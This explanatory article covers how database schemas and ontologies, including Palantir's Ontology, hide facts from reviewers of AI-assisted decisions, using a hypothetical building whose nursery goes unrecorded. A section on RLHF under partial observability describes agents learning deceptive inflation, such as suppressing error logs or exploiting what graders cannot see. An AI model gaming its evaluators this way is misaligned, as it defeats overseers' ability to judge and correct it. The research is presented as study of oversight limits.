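# How data schemas and ontologies limit what overseers of AI-assisted decisions can notice

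## What is a data schema, and what does it decide before anyone reviews a case?

A data schema defines what a database can hold. It determines which kinds of things get an entry, how entries can link to one another, which details each entry can include, and which values those details can take. Someone writes the schema before the first entry goes in, and changing it later usually takes a lot of work, so early choices tend to last. Hospitals, tax offices, banks and armies all keep records in databases with schemas.

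AI agents, meaning programs that use a language model to look things up and take steps on their own, depend heavily on such records. An agent that recommends which benefit claims to investigate works only from rows of data about the claimants. The *reviewer*, the person who checks its recommendation, often works from the same rows. The word *overseer* covers reviewers as well as the auditors, courts and regulators who check from further away. If the database has no place for a relevant fact, the agent cannot take it into account. The reviewer isn't prompted to ask about it either, because a field that nobody created doesn't appear on the screen, even as a blank.

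### The parts of a schema

An *entity type* is a kind of thing the schema includes, such as a person, building or payment. A *relation* is a permitted link between entities, such as "owns" or "phoned". A *field* is a slot for one attribute of an entity, such as a building's address. Designers often restrict a field to a fixed list of *permitted values*, which most people know as a drop-down menu. A *record* is the filled-in entry for one entity, such as a particular building or payment.

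William Kent's *Limitations of Record Based Information Models* (1979) is the classic account of the assumptions behind this format. It defines a record as "a fixed sequence of field values, conforming to a static description". A fixed sequence works well when everything of one type has the same attributes, as employees mostly do. Kent's counterexample is clothing. A record type for all clothes, from socks to hats to trousers, would need sleeve length, heel size, inseam and some two dozen other fields, most of which would be empty for any one garment.

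An empty field, called a *null*, may mean that the value is unknown, that the field does not apply, or that nobody asked. Software must apply some rule to missing information. Under the *closed-world assumption*, it treats anything missing from the database as false, while under the *open-world assumption*, it treats it as unknown. Some databases also keep *provenance*, a record of where each value came from, when, and who or what entered it.

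People choose the categories in a schema. In *The Entity-Relationship Model* (1976), Peter Chen notes that some people see marriage as an entity and others see it as a relationship between two entities. Chen left the decision to the "enterprise administrator", who should pick whatever suits the organisation. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from an industry and research summit, still lists among its unsolved problems how domain experts, engineers and agents should share responsibility for getting the definitions right.

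The statement calls these definitions an *ontology*, which is a schema that also states what its terms mean and how they relate. For instance, an ontology might state that every nursery is a childcare provider and that every childcare provider needs a licence. *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (2026), a design for AI systems in companies, describes the enterprise ontology as "the semantic authority over what exists and what is permitted".

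A *knowledge graph* stores data as entities joined by named relations. In an example from *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024), the ontology supplies the concepts "Company" and "Country", the graph holds the instances Samsung and Korea, and a phone's price of 800 euros is attached to the phone as a plain value. Someone still has to add each new class or relation to a graph, although this is easier than adding a column to a traditional table.

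Most organisations have many databases, each with its own schema. A *data-fusion layer* is software that maps them all into one shared schema, so that a user can look up a person or a building once and see what every department holds. To do this, the software must perform *entity resolution*, which means deciding whether two records describe the same thing. For example, the tax office may list a building as "14 Mill Lane" while another office lists it as "Old Mill Works, rear entrance". *Semantic Web* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that entity resolution is closely related to schema matching, which means working out which field in one database corresponds to which field in another.

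### One building, from the report to the screen

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a city agency uses an AI agent to rank 6,000 buildings for safety inspection.

In 2022 a surveyor from the city's tax office visits 14 Mill Lane to value it. The surveyor's report, a two-page PDF, describes a joinery workshop on the ground floor with two spray booths for varnish. A nursery, which opened in 2020, is upstairs at the back and has its own entrance. It takes 24 children on weekdays from 7:30 a.m. to 6 p.m.

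A clerk then updates the building's record. The "use" field offers residential, commercial and industrial, because the tax office drew up the list to match the city's three property tax rates. Under the tax rules the building is industrial, since the joinery takes up most of the floor area, so the clerk picks that. The PDF goes into the tax office's archive, and so far everyone has done the job correctly.

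Years later, the safety agency builds its ranking on the same records. It instructs an AI agent to rank buildings by the harm a fire would do, with extra weight for people who would need help getting out. The agent gets its information by calling a building search function. The function's *tool schema* is a typed definition that lists the required inputs and their permitted values. Its "use" input accepts only the same three words, so the agent could not use the function to search for nurseries even if explicitly instructed to.

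The agent ranks 14 Mill Lane 412th. The agency has enough inspectors for 150 buildings this quarter. A reviewer spot-checking entries below that cutoff opens this one.

| Fact | Valuation report | Building record | What the agent reads | Reviewer's screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joinery with two spray booths | Yes | "Industrial" | "Industrial" | "Industrial" |
| Nursery, 24 children | Yes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
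| Floor area | 1,900 m² | 1,900 m² | 1,900 m² | 1,900 m² |
| Year built | 1964 | 1964 | 1964 | 1964 |
| Last safety inspection | Not covered | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Agent's reason for the rank | – | – | – | "Industrial use, no overnight occupants, no open violations" |

The reviewer compares the agent's reason with the record and finds that it matches. The reason is also true, since the building is industrial by the city's definition, nobody sleeps there, and it has no open violations. A more conscientious reviewer could check every word on the screen against the database and still approve the rank. How much the agency loses depends on how many "industrial" buildings have such a tenant and what it would cost to find out.

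The spray booths went missing as well, incidentally. The agent cannot tell a varnishing shop from a shed full of bricks.

If the form had a comments box, the clerk could have typed "nursery upstairs" into it. In 1979, Kent regarded such boxes as a crude workaround for facts nobody had anticipated, and complained that systems could do little with them beyond searching for words. Language models have largely removed that complaint, since they read free text well. But a tax clerk has no particular reason to mention young children, and even if the clerk did, whoever configures the search function would have to include comments in what it returns.

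### The same path on a commercial platform

Commercial software does this too, under other names. The US military's Maven targeting system uses software from the American company Palantir. Palantir publishes detailed documentation of its main data platform, Foundry, and of AIP, the set of AI tools that runs on top of it. Both are built around a layer the company calls the Ontology. This is a data-fusion layer in the sense above, and both people and agents see and change data through it.

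Palantir's *Core concepts* defines an ontology as "a categorization of the world". Its four main building blocks are *object types*, which define entities or events; *properties*, which define their characteristics; *link types*, which define relationships between two object types; and *action types*, which define sets of changes that a user can make. Palantir compares an object type to a whole spreadsheet table, an object to a row, and a property to a column. Designers can also restrict what a property may contain. Palantir's *Types reference* lists enumerations, which are fixed lists of permitted values, among the common restrictions. Microsoft has a comparable layer that turns raw rows into "governed, typed business objects" for tools and agents to reason over.

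Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, a text for pasting into an AI agent's conversation window, describes how Foundry turns data into objects. Connectors copy data from source systems into datasets, further code cleans and combines them, and the Ontology then turns each row of the result into an object. In Foundry, 14 Mill Lane would be an object of type Building with the property value "industrial".

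Users change objects by applying actions, so the available action types limit what a reviewer can put into the system. Palantir's *Action types* gives the example of assigning an employee to a new role. The human resources officer fills in a standard form, and the software changes the role, links the employee to the new manager and can notify both managers. A reviewer at the safety agency might likewise have an action called "Schedule inspection" but none for recording that there is a nursery upstairs. Even a reviewer who knew about the nursery would then have nowhere in the application to enter it.

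Agents work through the same layer, and the person who builds an agent makes a second selection from it. According to Palantir's *Tools*, the builder gives the agent an "object query" tool and names the object types the language model can access. The builder can also narrow the list of properties, which Palantir says improves efficiency because the model has less text to process. An agent may therefore run without a fact that was correctly recorded in its field, because the builder left out that property to shorten the input.

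The builder also decides whether the agent's actions run automatically or wait for a user's confirmation. If they wait, the agent fills in the properties that the action requires and asks the user to approve, according to a reply to AryanThadani02's forum question *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?* The user then sees a completed form. Another tool lets the agent ask the user to clarify something, which could in principle bring in a fact from outside the database. In the Mill Lane case nothing would trigger it, since every field in the record has a value.

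The documentation also shows that the schema need not be an absolute limit on what an AI agent can find. AIP Analyst, an agent for answering questions about an organisation's data, can look beneath the Ontology. Palantir's *Capabilities* lists tools for retrieving the dataset behind an object type and for reading or searching PDFs, all of which users can switch on or off. An agent of this kind could find the nursery on the second page of the report if it had access to the tax office's archive, but it is less clear whether it would look. The archive would have to be on the platform, and something would have to prompt the agent to open the file of a building that looks unremarkable. A model could read all 6,000 reports in advance and extract the important facts, and Palantir lists extraction from text among the uses of its AI tools. However, someone would still have to choose which properties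 to create for those facts.

Palantir claims in *The Ontology system* that each data integration helps build a "full-fidelity representation of the operational world" that humans and agents share. Its *Why create an Ontology?* gives the example of a fictional medical equipment maker whose agent responds to a supply failure by proposing a new plan for allocating materials and handing it to a human analyst for final review. Palantir wrote this example to illustrate its own product, and in it the ontology already contains everything the analyst needs.

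"Full fidelity" is hard to reconcile with the company's more practical advice to builders, which is to leave things out. Palantir's *Ontology design* guide warns against the "kitchen sink", an object type that copies every column from the source system. For each column, the builder should ask, "Would someone ever need to see, search, or filter by this?" The guide excludes timestamps that matter only to data engineers, such as the time of the last data load, which stay in the underlying dataset. The advice is sensible, because important fields are hard to find on a screen with 150 mostly empty properties. But the builder chooses the columns in advance, for the uses they can foresee, so a reviewer with an unforeseen question may find that the relevant field was left out.

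The same Palantir guide contains advice that would have kept the nursery from being left out of the model. Its first best-practice principle is to model the real world and only then map the source data into the model, and it lists copying a source table column by column as an error. A builder who followed this would have asked what a safety inspector needs to know about a building before turning to the tax office's three-value list. Once someone decided that occupants mattered, Foundry could represent those at Mill Lane with a small change. The guide recommends extending an established object type by linking a new one to it, so a new type called Occupancy, linked to Building, could record both the joinery and the nursery.

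People's worries tend to shape what they decide matters. *Programming Insight* (Udekwu, 2017), a doctoral dissertation on Palantir's earlier investigative software, concluded that the software's structuring categories were "neither fundamental nor disinterested". On Udekwu's reading, they grew out of the threats that organisations had in mind: whistleblowers, malicious insiders, cybercriminals and terrorists. The study interprets public material such as demonstration videos and patent filings, and it predates the AI agents, so it cannot show how any particular client's schema came about. Still, a tax office's list of uses also grows out of what the office is worried about.

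### Kent, and Bowker and Star

The worry about schemas predates AI agents by several decades. In *Data and Reality*, Kent (1978) compared data structures to maps, which are useful but artificial and differ from the ground. Kent's most relevant argument for reviewers is that learning a data model changes how people see their own information. Kent wrote that nobody recognises their information in a new model straight away. They struggle to fit their problem to the tool, and much of what seems to be learning is "a conditioning of his perceptions". The user comes to accept the model's assumptions as fact and to dismiss the cases where it fails as trivial. On this view, after enough years with the three-value list, the agency's staff would think of the city as having three kinds of building.

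Kent drew this observation from experience as a practitioner, without experimental evidence. Kent also thought that people need models and can share them well enough for a narrow purpose. People can easily agree on how to keep a warehouse inventory, but agreement gets harder as more people and purposes are involved. The tax office's list went wrong in this way when a second agency began to rely on it for a different purpose.

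Two decades later, *Sorting Things Out* (1999), by the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, examined classification systems at work, from the causes of death on medical forms to race under apartheid. Its central argument is that a classification, once it is part of working infrastructure, becomes "relatively invisible without losing any of that power" (quoted in Morville's reading notes on the book). Bowker and Star's discussion of the International Classification of Diseases closely parallels Mill Lane. They observe that it is hard to reduce a complex series of conditions to a single cause of death, but the system exists to prevent deaths, not to describe each one fully. Someone who later consults the statistics for another reason sees only the single cause.

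Bowker and Star wrote that every category unavoidably favours one point of view over another. They objected to categories that people can no longer see and therefore don't argue with, but they did not conclude that people should stop classifying.

### Four ways a fact can fail to reach the reviewer

The reviewer at the safety agency could have missed the nursery for four different reasons, which call for different repairs.

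The first is a *missing field*, where a relevant fact has no place in the schema. The building record has no field for a second use or for the number of children inside. Such gaps also occur in ordinary data. *AgentOnto* (2026), a study of AI agents for business analysis, used a set of retail tasks that required 46 business concepts the database schema did not capture. Some of these may be definitions that can be computed from existing columns rather than missing facts, but an agent given only the schema would still lack those definitions.

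In a *merged category*, different situations receive the same value in an existing field. Mill Lane and an unstaffed storage depot are both "industrial". The nursery case has both a merged category and a missing field, which are easy to confuse but need different repairs. Adding a fourth value, "mixed", would distinguish Mill Lane from the depot, but no one would learn from it that there are children upstairs. Adding "other" would be worse, since it would create what Bowker and Star call a garbage category, where people put whatever they do not know what to do with.

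A *stale value* is in a suitable field but is out of date. Suppose the schema did have a field for childcare, and a surveyor entered "none" in 2018, two years before the nursery opened. Palantir warns builders that properties go stale when they duplicate values someone maintains elsewhere, and advises storing each fact once.

Finally, there is the *unlinked source*, where the fact is recorded in a system that the decision doesn't use. The city's childcare licensing office has had the nursery and its 24 places on file since 2020, but the safety agency's ranking uses the tax office's data and nothing from licensing. A data-fusion layer might fix that if entity resolution can match the licence to the building's tax record, which may be difficult because the licence gives the address as "Old Mill Works, rear entrance".

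Only missing fields and merged categories are faults of the schema itself, and the clerk at Mill Lane could not have fixed them by being more careful. A stale value is a failure of upkeep and an unlinked source is a failure of integration, and both can happen under an excellent schema. The distinction is slightly less clear in practice, because a schema that stores no date with a value makes staleness harder to spot, and one with no relation between buildings and licences leaves no way to link the licensing data. An agency that mistakes one fault for another can waste money. It could re-survey all 6,000 buildings, enter every result correctly, and still have "industrial" next to 14 Mill Lane.

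## Which facts can a reviewer not recover from the record, however careful the review?

Suppose the storage depot, which is also recorded as "industrial", is at 9 Quay Street and has the same floor area, year of construction and date of last inspection as 14 Mill Lane. The two records then differ only in the address, which does not help a reviewer who knows neither street. One of the buildings has 24 children upstairs, but a reviewer who works from the records alone has no grounds for treating the two buildings differently, however long the review takes.

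Let S be the set of all conditions a building could be in, described as finely as anyone might want, and let R be the set of records the schema allows. The schema and the clerk's instructions together define a function f that assigns a record f(s) to each condition s. A reviewer who uses only the record follows some rule d that assigns an action to each record. If two conditions s₁ and s₂ produce the same record, then f(s₁) = f(s₂), so d(f(s₁)) = d(f(s₂)), and the reviewer takes the same action in both cases.

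The rule d can be anything, including a checklist, a panel of fire engineers, or an AI model much better than any that exists. A reviewer who tosses a coin might treat Mill Lane and Quay Street differently on the day, but each still has the same chance of an inspection. More careful review can improve d, but it doesn't change f.

The statistician David Blackwell worked out the general theory in the early 1950s. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used "experiment" for any observation whose outcome depends on an unknown state of the world, possibly with randomness. Looking up a record is an experiment in this sense, even when clerks make mistakes. Blackwell defined a decision procedure as a function from the observed outcome to an action, which is the rule d above.

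Blackwell compared experiments in two ways. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, in every decision problem, it allows every pattern of expected losses that the other allows. It is *sufficient* for the other if someone could use its outcome and random numbers to faithfully imitate the other's outcome without knowing the true state. Economists now call the imitation a *garbling*. Blackwell proved in 1951 that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, and proved the converse for problems with two possible states. Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives a modern wording, in which source A is a garbling of source B exactly when every Bayesian decision maker can do at least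 as well with B as with A.

Deleting a field from a schema is a garbling in Blackwell's sense, because anyone with the fuller record can produce the shorter one by hiding a column. By Blackwell's theorem, the shorter record therefore can't be better for any decision, and a reviewer usually can't reconstruct the fuller record from it. Similarly, Liu (2026) notes in *Blackwell Boundaries* that an operator can deliberately degrade a rich monitoring log, but a poor log need not support every policy that the rich one did. The theorem assumes that reviewers can ignore a useless field without effort. Real reviewers get lost on crowded screens, so the usual advice to builders to leave things out still applies.

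Many pairs of schemas have no overall ranking. One might have a field for spray booths but none for nurseries, and another the reverse, so neither is a garbling of the other. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which applies Blackwell's criterion to medical classification, reaches the general conclusion that without such dominance "there is no context-free ranking". Which schema is better depends on the decision. A fire service deciding where to keep foam would want the spray booths, while one planning evacuations would want the nurseries.

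### What the nursery field is worth

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 buildings with "industrial" in the use field house a nursery. Inspecting a building carries a loss of 2, in any unit the city chooses. Skipping the inspection carries a loss of 30 if there is a nursery, averaged over the chance of a fire, and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Cost of inspections | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
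| Skip all 1,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Inspect 100 at random | 200 | 1,350 | 1,550 |
| Inspect all 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Inspect the 50 with a nursery | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With the record alone, skipping a building leads to an average loss of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, and inspecting it leads to a loss of 2. The best available policy is therefore to skip every building, for a total loss of 1,500. The policy in the last row lowers that total by 1,400, but it requires a nursery field, which the record lacks. Closer review of the record cannot recover the difference, and a reviewer who has only the record makes no mistake by skipping every building.

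Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, derive an exact formula for this kind of loss. With two possible states and two actions, the formula multiplies each state's probability by the loss from choosing the wrong action in that state, and the smaller product is the unavoidable loss. Wrongly skipping a nursery loses 28, so that product is 0.05 × 28 = 1.4. Wrongly inspecting a depot loses 2, so the other is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The unavoidable loss is therefore 1.4 per building, or 1,400 for the thousand. Meng and colleagues also checked the theory in a simulation where an object's orientation and its mirror image gave identical measured positions but required opposite actions. The loss remained even though the decision maker had full knowledge of the physics.

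The analysis splits the total loss into the loss that missing information makes unavoidable and the loss from using the available information badly. Training reviewers, adding a second reviewer or buying a better model can reduce only the second.

Giving two states the same record does no harm if the same action is best for both. The tax office charges 14 Mill Lane and the depot at the same rate, so it loses nothing by merging them. If skipping any industrial building caused a loss of more than 2, the safety agency would inspect them all and wouldn't need the nursery field either. With the figures used here, the loss from leaving out the field peaks at about 1,870, when one building in 15 has a nursery and inspecting and skipping are equally good. The loss falls as nurseries become more common than that. If half the buildings had one, the agency would inspect them all, and the field would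 save only the 1,000 that goes to inspecting the other half.

Other fields can recover some of the loss. Suppose the record had a field for a second entrance, and 200 of the 1,000 buildings had one, including 40 of the 50 nurseries. Inspecting those 200 buildings would cost the agency 400, and missing the other ten nurseries would cost 300, for a total of 700. An AI model is well suited to finding such correlations, and here it would save 800 of the 1,400 without a nursery field. But it would still treat the other ten nurseries the same as depots with matching records.

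### Links that lose or invent facts

A schema can also lose facts in the way it connects records, even if every entry is correct. Suppose one table in a city's procurement database lists the parts each supplier sells, and another lists the parts each project uses. Adams sells bolts, and Baker sells bolts and cable. A new dock and a new station each use bolts and cable.

Suppose someone asks which projects Adams supplies. Adams sells bolts, and the dock and the station both use bolts, so following the links gives both projects. In fact, the station buys all its bolts from Baker. Codd's *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (1970), which introduced the table-based design of most business databases, called this error the *connection trap*. The conclusion is valid only if chaining the supplier–part and part–project relations gives exactly the supplier–project relation. An agent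 that answers questions by following links through a knowledge graph can make the same error, and a reviewer who checks each link will find them all true.

The city could add a third table showing which suppliers serve which projects. It would list Adams with the dock, and Baker with both the dock and the station, which would answer the question about Adams. If Baker's bolts then turned out to be defective, the city would have to decide whether to close the dock.

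| Delivery | Possible history A | Possible history B |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, bolts, to the dock | Yes | Yes |
| Baker, bolts, to the station | Yes | Yes |
| Baker, cable, to the dock | Yes | Yes |
| Baker, cable, to the station | Yes | Yes |
| Baker, bolts, to the dock | No | Yes |

Both histories produce the same three tables, which show that Baker sells bolts, the dock uses bolts, and Baker serves the dock, whether or not Baker's bolts ever went there. Codd's paper contains an example with the same structure, using letters and numbers. A delivery is a relation among three things, and splitting it into pairs can destroy information that recombining the pairs won't restore. Giving each delivery its own record, with the supplier, part and project named together, preserves that information. The choice between entity and relationship, which looked like a matter of taste in Chen's marriage example,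 here determines whether anyone can tell whose bolts are in the dock.

### Empty fields and closed worlds

Now suppose the city responds by adding a "children on site" field to the building record. The next year the field is blank for three buildings. At the first, nobody answered the door. The second is an electricity substation that people enter only for repairs, and the surveyor thought the question did not apply. The surveyor visited the third before the field existed. The first building needs another visit, the substation needs nothing, and the third needs someone to ask the question for the first time. The database stores the same null for all three, so null is also a merged category.

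Searches can also leave out records with nulls. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a comparison with a null is neither true nor false, so a search for buildings with no children on site omits buildings where that field is blank, and so does a search for buildings with at least one child. A reviewer who receives both lists could mistake them for the whole city unless they add up the totals.

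A table can be missing a whole row as well as a value, and what a missing row implies depends on whether the closed-world assumption is made. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977), which appeared as a book chapter in 1978, named the assumption. One of its examples has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and a table in which only a and b teach student B. If someone asks who does not teach B, the answer under the closed-world assumption is c and d. Under the open-world assumption the database supports no answer, because nothing in it rules out that c and d also teach B.

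Reiter had a good practical reason for the closed-world reading. Negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones, and without this reading an airline would have to list every pair of cities that each of its flights does not connect. But the reading assumes complete knowledge of whatever the table covers. Reiter thought this assumption was justified in most applications. In a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, Imielinski (1999) described the two readings as equally reasonable.

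Whether a missing entry means "no" or "unknown" depends on how the table was compiled. The childcare licensing office's list of nurseries should be nearly complete, because operating without a licence is illegal, so a building that isn't on it is probably not a nursery. An empty comments box on a tax form, by contrast, is very weak evidence. Someone has to record which tables are complete for which purposes, and auditors can then use that record.

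Reiter also showed that the closed-world assumption can contradict the data. Suppose a database records that a nursery is at either 14 or 16 Mill Lane, but nobody knows which. Neither address can be proved from the database, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the recorded fact that one of them is correct. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a large class of databases, broadly those without "either/or" facts.

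Reiter's *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981) describes a related assumption, called domain closure, that the individuals in the database are "all and only the existing individuals". A ranking of the city's 6,000 buildings depends on this assumption. If someone has built a classroom behind the joinery without telling the city, the classroom has no rank.

The closed-world assumption can give a wrong answer only to a question the schema can express, such as a search on the "children on site" field.

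### Uncertainty and unawareness

A reviewer who sees the field "children on site" left blank may wonder whether any children are there. Economists call this uncertainty, and they model it as not knowing which of a list of possible states of the world is the actual one. If the screen has no such field, the reviewer may never consider children at all, which is usually called *unawareness*.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates unawareness with someone who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations rule out the planned position of the driveway. The example comes from the economist Hart's own experience. We would naturally say that the owner doesn't know the regulations forbid the driveway, but it would be absurd to say that the owner is aware of not knowing this.

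Dekel and colleagues asked whether the standard model can represent such a person. They set three requirements, which are easiest to follow with an example event, "there is a nursery upstairs".

- If the reviewer is unaware of the nursery possibility, they do not know that there is a nursery, and they do not know that they do not know it.
- The reviewer can never know that they are unaware of that specific possibility, because knowing it would mean having thought of it.
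- If the reviewer is unaware of the possibility, they are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models usually add that a person knows anything that is true in every possible state. Combined with the earlier assumptions, this means that nobody in the model is ever unaware of anything. One of those assumptions is that people never know they are unaware of a particular thing. The statement "the reviewer does not know that they are unaware of the nursery" is therefore true in every state, so the reviewer knows it. But a reviewer who was unaware of the nursery would also be unaware of that unawareness, and so could not know the statement. Dekel and colleagues explain informally that a person who is unaware of something cannot fully understand the list of states, but the standard model assumes that they do.

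*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; final version 2006) gets around this with a model that has many lists of states, each written in its own vocabulary, with richer vocabularies above poorer ones. A person reasons within one list and may have no access to those above it. The model fits a schema closely. On the upper list, an industrial building with a nursery and one without are separate states. The lower list has only "industrial", and the function f from the start of this section takes each state on the upper list to its counterpart on the lower one. A reviewer who thinks in the three-value vocabulary can be perfectly rational about every state on their list and still have no state that includes the nursery.

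Two papers dispute the impossibility result. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) argues that Dekel and colleagues did not establish their claim, and that standard models can handle two of three notions of awareness. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that anyone with genuine unawareness violates the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state, so the assumption cannot count against the standard model. Both disputes are about which mathematics to use, and neither affects the distinction between a blank field and an absent one.

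Unawareness can also increase the loss, depending on how common nurseries are. In the city with 50 nurseries, a reviewer who knows that 5% of industrial buildings contain one will skip every building, and so will a reviewer who has never thought of nurseries, so unawareness adds nothing to the loss. If there are 100 nurseries, a reviewer who knows this will inspect every building, for a loss of 2,000. The unaware reviewer will still skip them all, for a loss of 3,000. Telling the reviewer how common nurseries are would avoid the extra 1,000 without a new field.

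Any safety reviewer knows about nurseries. Unawareness here means only that the reviewer doesn't think of them when she reads "industrial" on a screen. Whether people actually overlook absent information in this way is a question for experiments.

### Training an agent on what reviewers can see

Developers also use people's judgments to train AI systems. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then optimise the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluators see everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where they see only part of it.

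Lang and colleagues model an AI system that has the full state of the world and an evaluator who has only an observation of it. The evaluator forms a belief about the state from that observation and tends to prefer the option with the higher expected value under that belief, more reliably when the difference is large. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then favours whatever behaviour looks best to the evaluator. For their main theorem, Lang and colleagues also assume that the same state always produces the same observation. They prove that if training and the evaluator's true interests favour different behaviour, the trained system must show at least one of two faults relative to the best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the system increases the evaluator's overestimates of its performance and scores better in training. In *overjustification*, it reduces the evaluator's underestimates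 but performs worse in reality.

In two examples, an agent installs software while an evaluator reads a log. In the first, the agent can suppress error messages, and the evaluator may prefer the clean log to one that records the failure. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message, so the agent learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

In the nursery example, deceptive inflation can occur without anyone lying. Suppose the agent can read the surveyors' reports but the reviewer who grades it sees only the records. The reviewer estimates that skipping an industrial building costs 1.5 and inspecting it costs 2, and so always prefers the agent to skip. Training then favours an agent that skips all 50 nurseries. Each of those decisions costs 30, while the reviewer thinks it costs 1.5. The city's total cost is again 1,500, although this time the agent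 had the information to reduce it to 100.

Developers can sometimes correct for what the reviewer can't see. But Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited feedback and exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, several different sets of values may fit the feedback equally well. They call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. In the nursery case, the developers could work out only that skipping an industrial building carries an average penalty of 1.5. That average fits a penalty of 30 for nurseries and 0 for other buildings, but also 0 for nurseries and about 1.58 for the others. An agent trained on the second set of values would have no incentive to protect the children.

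Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the software examples. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, and corrected training found it in three of the four. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that the ambiguity would remain. These are toy experiments, and the theorem depends on an idealised evaluator, but there is some evidence from people. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an early experiment in which evaluators watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. They also cite later work in which language models misled evaluators who had limited time or expertise.

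Lang and Forré offer a theory of when the ambiguity disappears. They describe the evaluator's view of the world as a set of features, and call the function from the system's behaviour to those features the evaluator's ontology. A separate function gives the features that the evaluator *believes* are present after each observation. Roughly, the ambiguity disappears if these beliefs, taken across all observations, are varied enough to reconstruct every combination of features that can occur. A reviewer who only sees "industrial" always has the same belief, 5% nursery and 95% something else, so the developers cannot separate the two. They could if the reviewer also graded some cases with the surveyor's report in hand. Lang and colleagues had likewise suggested combining a few full observations, which are harder to get, with many easier partial ones. The 2025 paper is purely theoretical, and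 it requires a model of what evaluators believe, which is hard to get.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that a reward model limited to current observations cannot distinguish some cases, and that the history of observations can help if the system's estimates of the hidden state are good enough. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that feedback data typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses and the rater's choice, but no direct measure of the rater's condition. Because the data schema lacks a field for that condition, a tired rater's careless click and a considered judgment can produce the same entry.

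### Getting outside the record

These limits don't apply to a reviewer who has other sources. If the reviewer's own child goes to the nursery, or the reviewer walks down Mill Lane on the way to work, the decision depends on more than f(s), and the reviewer may be able to tell the two buildings apart. The address, which was useless at the start of this section, now lets the reviewer connect the record to their memory of the street.

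*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) develops a way to value information by what it adds to the information another agent already has. By that standard, a reviewer who rereads the agent's inputs contributes no new information, though they may catch the agent using those inputs badly. Calling the occupiers can contribute a good deal. If each of the 1,000 calls costs 0.5 and every occupier answers truthfully, the total cost is 600 (500 for the calls and 100 for the 50 inspections), compared with 1,500 using the record alone. Any method of finding the nurseries is worth using if it costs less than 1.4 per building.

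The schema still matters when a reviewer has outside knowledge. Blackwell proved in 1951 that if one experiment is sufficient for another, it remains sufficient when the same independent observation is added to both. A knowledgeable reviewer can therefore never do better with the poorer record than with the fuller one. But a site visit has an advantage over a new field. Somebody has to think of nurseries before creating a field for them, while an inspector who goes up the back stairs at Mill Lane will find the children without having thought of them beforehand.

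## What do AI agents do when a fact or a question does not fit the schema?

An AI agent may come across a fact that its schema has no place for. It can report the mismatch, ask someone about it, or pick the closest available option and carry on. If it carries on, the reviewer usually has no sign that anything was missing. Agents face this choice when they turn documents into a database, answer questions from one, or fill in a form to take an action.

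### Turning documents into a graph

Suppose the city has a language model read all 6,000 surveyors' reports and build a knowledge graph from them. *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called MINE (Measure of Information in Nodes and Edges), which measures how much of a text's information ends up in the graph. The researchers had a language model write 100 articles of about 1,000 words each, on subjects from history to psychology. A model then picked 15 facts from each article, and the researchers checked them by hand.

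The program under test turns each article into a graph of subject–relation–object triples, such as (cryptocurrencies, provide control over, funds). For each fact, the test retrieves the entities closest to it in meaning, along with everything within two links of them. Another model then checks whether the fact follows from the retrieved triples alone.

The researchers' own program, KGGen, ran on GPT-4o and kept an average of 66% of the facts from articles only a few pages long. Microsoft's GraphRAG kept 48%, and OpenIE, an older program that works from the grammar of each sentence, kept 30%.

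The scores may be slightly too high. One of the facts was that decentralisation gives cryptocurrency users more control over their funds. KGGen's graph had one triple for cryptocurrencies being decentralised and another for them providing control over funds, and the judge accepted these as enough. But none of the triples that Mo and colleagues print connects the two, so the judge seems to have inferred the causal link itself.

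*SocraticKG* (Choi, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five language models. The table shows the percentage of facts each method kept.

| Language model | GraphRAG | KGGen | Direct extraction | SocraticKG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.7 | 56.7 | 66.5 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.5 | 44.3 | 68.5 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | 66.4 | 78.1 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.5 | 62.5 | 84.6 | 87.7 |
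| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.3 | 69.1 | 86.8 | 96.3 |

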